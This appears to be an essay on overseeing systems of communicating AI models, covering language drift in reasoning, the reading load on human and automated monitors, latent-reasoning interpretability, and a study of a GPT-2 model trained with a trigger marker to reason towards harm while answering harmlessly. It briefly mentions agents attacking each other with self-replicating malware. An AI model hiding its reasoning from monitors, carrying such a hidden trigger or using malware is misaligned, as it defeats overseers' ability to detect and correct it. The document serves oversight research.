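A specialist in computer security could be dangerous even at human level, especially since developers can run thousands of copies of it. The agents that fought over the program used self-replicating malware against each other without needing help from a specialist in another field, such as biology. If the system needs a general model to divide up unfamiliar problems, at least one part of it won't be a narrow specialist.

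A cap could also make each model harder to study. A network with fewer neurons than concepts has to represent several concepts with the same neurons, which researchers call superposition. The taxi network did this with its intersections. Commenters pointed out that smaller models may have to pack concepts more tightly. A specialist should need fewer concepts than a general model, which would reduce superposition, but nobody has shown that the two effects cancel out. Superposition wouldn't matter much if the messages were complete and accurate, but they often aren't, so overseers would sometimes need to look inside the models.

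Harmless parts can also make a harmful whole. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. Each agent tried to get its own jobs through by asking for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Asking for a place in a queue is harmless and easy to understand, and the trouble came only from many agents doing it at once.

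### How training changes the language

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, discussed a related design in which a language model keeps its whole picture of the world as text and consults it to make plans. Ruthenis doubts that the text would stay readable, and expects that the better such a system worked, the more its text would drift towards alien words, concepts and connections.

Users are already familiar with mild language drift. People call the style of Anthropic's models "Claudish", and some have built translators for it. One translator turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives that example and much worse ones, including a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning with the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions".

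They blame reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for a correct final answer. Training on written examples pulls the reasoning towards those examples, whereas a reward for the answer puts no pressure on the words that come before it. They measure drift as

LD(π) = average over questions *x* of Σ *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) ln [*P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) / π(*z*, *y* | *x*)],

where *z* is the reasoning, *y* is the answer, *P* is the probability that people would write them, and π is the probability that the model would. The measure is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and becomes large when the model almost never writes things that people often write.

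Sullivan and Koller prove that training on examples keeps drift below a fixed limit, while rewarding only the answers lets it grow without limit. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They conclude that developers may be unable to keep reasoning readable without making the strongest models worse.

The proof about the cap supports much less than that. Suppose people get a question right 90 per cent of the time, and a model writes exactly the same reasoning as they do but gets it right 99.9 per cent of the time. Its drift is

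0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.999) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.001) ≈ 0.37.

If the model gets one answer in a million wrong, its drift rises to 1.06, and the drift keeps growing as errors get rarer. By this measure, a model that writes perfect English can drift without limit just by being right more reliably. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that if a model followed people's mistaken reasoning with a correct answer, the reasoning would no longer mean what it used to. That is a good point about problems that people get wrong, but it doesn't show that a model has to become unreadable to be accurate.

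Experiments give better reasons to worry. Sullivan and Koller found more drift when a model had to learn something new than when training only brought out existing abilities. Separate training runs that began with the same model and data also developed different habits of language, so one model may be unable to read another's reasoning even if both had the same training. Sullivan and Koller cite earlier research by DeepSeek in which a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning easier to read but hurt performance. In another study they cite, models did considerably worse when the passages that people couldn't read were removed, so the strange text was useful.

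Training models together creates a similar pressure on their messages. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes agents that began with human language and were then rewarded only for succeeding at a shared task. Their messages stayed useful to them but moved away from ordinary language unless the designers added constraints on grammar and meaning. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) tested agents that sent each other numbers while playing games of cooperation. The numbers were mostly associated with the games' payoffs, but people found them hard to interpret.

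Hroššo's design could avoid some of this drift. Developers could train each specialist separately and connect them without joint training, as in Socratic Models, so that training would not reward the models for inventing a private code. Developers could also reward readability directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sets out a training objective of this kind. Both approaches may reduce performance, and a company whose competitors accept less readable messages would be under pressure to do the same.

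### 21,600 hours of reading a day

Suppose that developers keep the language plain. If 100 models each write 50 tokens a second, then in a day they produce

100 × 50 × 86,400 = 432 million tokens.

At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 324 million words. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need 21,600 hours to read them, so 2,700 people would have to read for eight hours every day.

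Real teams are already bigger than this. The thousand agents that repeated the Fermat project wrote about two billion tokens in 28.7 hours, judging by Martin's figures. About 3,500 people would have had to read nonstop to keep up. Instead, one program checked every command and file edit beforehand, and another reviewed each of the team's actions afterwards. The agents also had no internet access.

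Reading only the messages between models would be much faster than reading everything. If the 2.7 million messages in the Navier–Stokes project averaged 200 tokens, they would take 27,000 hours to read, while the full 130 billion tokens would take 6.5 million. But the messages leave things out, and stronger models may send more messages. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) reports tests in which groups of five agents could use a message board but weren't told to. Groups running Luna, the weakest OpenAI model tested, posted nothing, while groups running Astra posted about 35 messages per run. Ability wasn't the only factor, because another model posted about six times as many messages as two that performed nearly as well.

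Ruthenis sees a trade-off between readability and volume. If designers somehow forced a capable system to keep its picture of the world in plain text, Ruthenis expects it would need "terabytes upon terabytes" of interconnected text. One terabyte would take a person about 11 million hours to read. Ruthenis also expects that a system that did all its thinking over written text, running a language model for every step, would need far more computing power than the world will have in the near term. Hroššo's specialists could do most of their thinking internally, which saves computation but hides more of the thinking.

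If a program summarized the day's 432 million tokens at a thousandth of their length, three people could read the result in a working day. But the program would have to leave out nearly everything, and people would be relying on its choice of what to keep. That would undermine the purpose of reading the messages, which was to avoid having to trust a model that nobody understands.

An automated reader could instead check every message and pass on only the suspicious ones. If messages average 200 tokens, there would be 2.16 million of them a day. If the reader wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand, people would have 2,160 false alarms a day to look into. At five minutes each, that is 180 hours of work, or about 23 full-time staff. A large company could afford this, so automated readers make the volume manageable if they can recognise what matters.

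In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a model's written solution affected its chance of reaching its answer. They cut the solution off after each step, had the model finish it 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake, and the two remarks look almost equally important on the page. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the answer, but the second uncovered a sign error the model had made in placing a point, and raised the chance from about 52 to 94 per cent.

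AI judges that read the solutions picked out the steps that mattered better than a simple baseline did, but they fell far short of the best score the measurements allowed. Training a judge helped a lot with solutions that ended in a wrong answer and much less with those that ended in a right one. The solutions came from small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. The measure also misses some important steps. If a model always adds 32 and 16 before it answers "48", writing down that addition doesn't change the chance of the answer, because the model was going to write it anyway. Still, these results show that an overseer who needs to know which sentence changed the outcome often can't tell from the text.

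Long-winded text makes the task harder for automated readers as well as people. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that it hurts weaker models that oversee stronger ones. A weaker model is an attractive reader because it may be easier to trust. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) proposes a demanding test of whether such readers can tell that an argument fails even when its conclusion looks acceptable.

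### Wholes that people designed to be understood

Neural networks are one argument against the idea that a system is understandable if its parts are. Engineers know how transistors work, how to connect them into a processor, how to write a programming language for it and how to train a neural network in that language. They understand every piece and how the pieces connect, but not what the trained network is doing.

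Ivan Vendrov accepts this but says it doesn't settle the matter. People can choose to put understandable parts together in an understandable way, and Vendrov says they do so all the time, as in chip factories with billions of components and the Linux operating system with its tens of millions of lines of code. Vendrov thinks doing the same with AI is mostly a matter of organising a large engineering project. Another commenter replied that people understand such systems only at a high level, which isn't enough for solid guarantees. The reply is fair, since serious software faults are common, but engineers can usually trace a fault to its source, which they can rarely do in a neural network.

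The designers of a factory decide what each machine may pass to the next and reject anything that doesn't fit. Vendrov's other examples have similar controls, but a group of chatbots doesn't. Lean provided this kind of control in the Fermat project, so nobody had to understand how an agent found a proof. In that respect, the whole was easier to understand than its parts. But Lean guarantees only that the mathematics is correct, so Anthropic still needed other programs to monitor what the agents did.

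English sentences don't constrain the models in this way. Some supporters of dividing up AI's work consider language a good interface, while critics find it leaky. The critics' main complaint is that people often can't express what they want clearly enough for someone else to provide it, as happens with clients and builders. They worry less about disagreements over what "tree" means. A specialist can read a vague request and still do something nobody intended.

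A whole can also be easier to predict than its parts if their quirks cancel out. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of making a certain mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about ten agents will make it, and there will almost never be more than 30. If the agents are identical copies in identical situations, there may be a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 make it. Anthropic's agents behaved somewhat like identical copies. When 30 of them started work on a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. Hroššo's specialists would have different training, which should make them less alike and gives his design an advantage over a team of copies.

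Vendrov thinks the main problem is that it might be much easier to build an equally powerful system that nobody can understand. The chess system is a small example, because it worked better with vectors that people couldn't read.

### Finding the parts after training

In *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, Daniel Filan wants people to understand the systems that developers build and use that understanding to filter out dangerous ones before they are released. He does not offer a plan for building a safe system.

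A critic who discussed the post with Filan and others distinguished two ways developers might come to understand a large network. They could build small networks that each do one thing, learn how each one works, and combine them into larger networks that they also understand. This is how companies come to understand the laptops they make. Alternatively, they could train one large network in a way that encourages it to form modules, then try to work out what the modules do. The critic compared this to studying a laptop that fell from the sky before anyone had built one.

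Building from understood parts is slow, and the critic expected it to produce weaker systems than training everything together. Sutton's bitter lesson supports that expectation. Studying a network after training avoids that drawback but may be very expensive. The critic roughly estimated that training one image classifier cost $50 and that researchers had spent about ten years of work on understanding it. At $250,000 a year, that work cost $2.5 million, or 50,000 times as much as the training.

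Filan replied that researchers had learned from that effort what to look for, so later networks should take less work. He also expected the cost of training to grow faster than the size of the network, which would make understanding a smaller share of the total. The figures are old guesses, but they show why a method that takes years for each network is of little use to a company that releases several models a year. Automated research could greatly reduce the cost, though it would again mean trusting one model's output about another.

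The critic also suggested combining the two approaches. Developers would train a moderately capable system as a whole, find its modules, work out what they do, and use them as parts of a more capable system. Han and colleagues found that language models develop partly separate groups of neurons, which makes the search for modules more promising, but these groups overlap and are far from being removable, reusable parts.

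### Studying the connections first

Ruthenis thinks researchers should start with the connections between modules rather than the modules themselves. Suppose a customer wants to order a statue from a sculptor. The customer's message has to pick out one statue from all those the sculptor could make. If there are too many to number, the message will describe the statue's features, such as how many people it shows and their expressions. Each feature has to mean the same thing in every order, or the sculptor will make the wrong statue.

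Ruthenis expects training to produce similar formats inside a neural network. If one module recognises objects and another makes plans, the planner can use the recogniser's output only if its format stays consistent. Ruthenis calls such a format an internal interface, and gives two reasons for studying it first. Once researchers understood the format, they could read every message that used it, much as someone who learns a programming language can read many programs. They could also alter a message with fewer side effects than by changing the network's parameters, because the channel exists to carry information from one part to another.

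A programmer objected that useful systems don't need clear modules. The programmer had spent five years reading the code of a widely used database, where a single function runs to more than 1,500 lines, refers to hundreds of variables and is used in nearly every search. Two decades of improvements had made it work well without making it tidy. Training a neural network could have the same result, since it favours whatever lowers the error, whether or not that keeps the parts of the network separate.

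The evidence so far supports Ruthenis's idea in simple cases, such as the Othello and taxi networks, where researchers could read and edit the records of position. But each of those networks dealt with one small world. Han and colleagues left out the parts of the network that move information between tokens, which are an obvious place to look for interfaces, so their study doesn't test the idea in large models.

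A format may also be of little use outside the model it comes from. When Deng and colleagues passed stored numbers from one model to another, the transfer worked only if the two models' numbers were almost identical. Someone who decoded one model's interfaces might therefore have to start again with the next. The vectors that engineers put between two models, as in Helix, would be a good place to try Ruthenis's approach, because researchers at least know where the interface is.

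### Reading latent thoughts

If people could learn to read hidden states, a system wouldn't need to use words to be understandable. The dispute over Astra was partly about whether people could learn this. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied small models trained with Coconut and CODI. In one problem, the model has to work out how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten vocabulary items that best matched each latent step of a Coconut model. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 topped the lists at different steps, in the order a person would calculate them.

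They then searched for complete solutions of this kind in a large set of arithmetic problems. The search found an expected solution in 65 to 93 per cent of cases when the models answered correctly, depending on the model, but in only 24 to 36 per cent when they answered wrongly. It found solutions borrowed from unrelated problems at most 8 per cent of the time, so the lists weren't so long that any solution would appear in them.

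Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to read the steps without knowing the solution. They guessed which calculation a step represented, changed one of its numbers in the question, and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. For the smaller Coconut model, they found a full solution in 93 per cent of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such checks, and in 67 per cent if it had to pass all three. The share was up to 49 percentage points lower for a Coconut model about eight times larger, while CODI's results hardly changed with size.

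These checks show that the latent steps depend on the numbers in the question. They don't show that the answer depends on those steps, which Aswal and colleagues tested by copying steps between problems. In arithmetic, the answers did shift. The two studies are fairly good evidence that small models do recognisable arithmetic in their hidden states. But both Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, which may be why their steps resemble written ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their methods may fail on models that learn to reason in hidden states during initial training, as a looped transformer could.

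Designers can also build in a translator. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a model with a separate decoder that turns its latent thoughts into written steps. On about half the questions, the decoded text contained every expected intermediate result in the right order, a higher share than for any method it was compared with. On the rest, some results were missing or out of order, and an overseer would most want to read the thoughts when the reasoning was unusual.

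Detecting bad intentions may not require a translation. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained a version of GPT-2 with Coconut on stories about moral choices. The model learned to reason towards a harmful action when the question contained a marker, but to give a harmless answer unless a second marker was also present. With only the first marker, more than 91 per cent of its answers were harmless. A linear probe could still distinguish these cases from ordinary ones with 89 per cent accuracy at the first latent step and 58 per cent at the sixth, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

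Ramjee takes this as evidence that the model plans harm early and then suppresses it. But the first marker was present in every "harmful" case used to train or test the probe. A probe that only detected traces of the marker could produce the same scores, including the decline as the traces faded. Repeating the test with a marker that has no effect on the model's reasoning would show which explanation is right.
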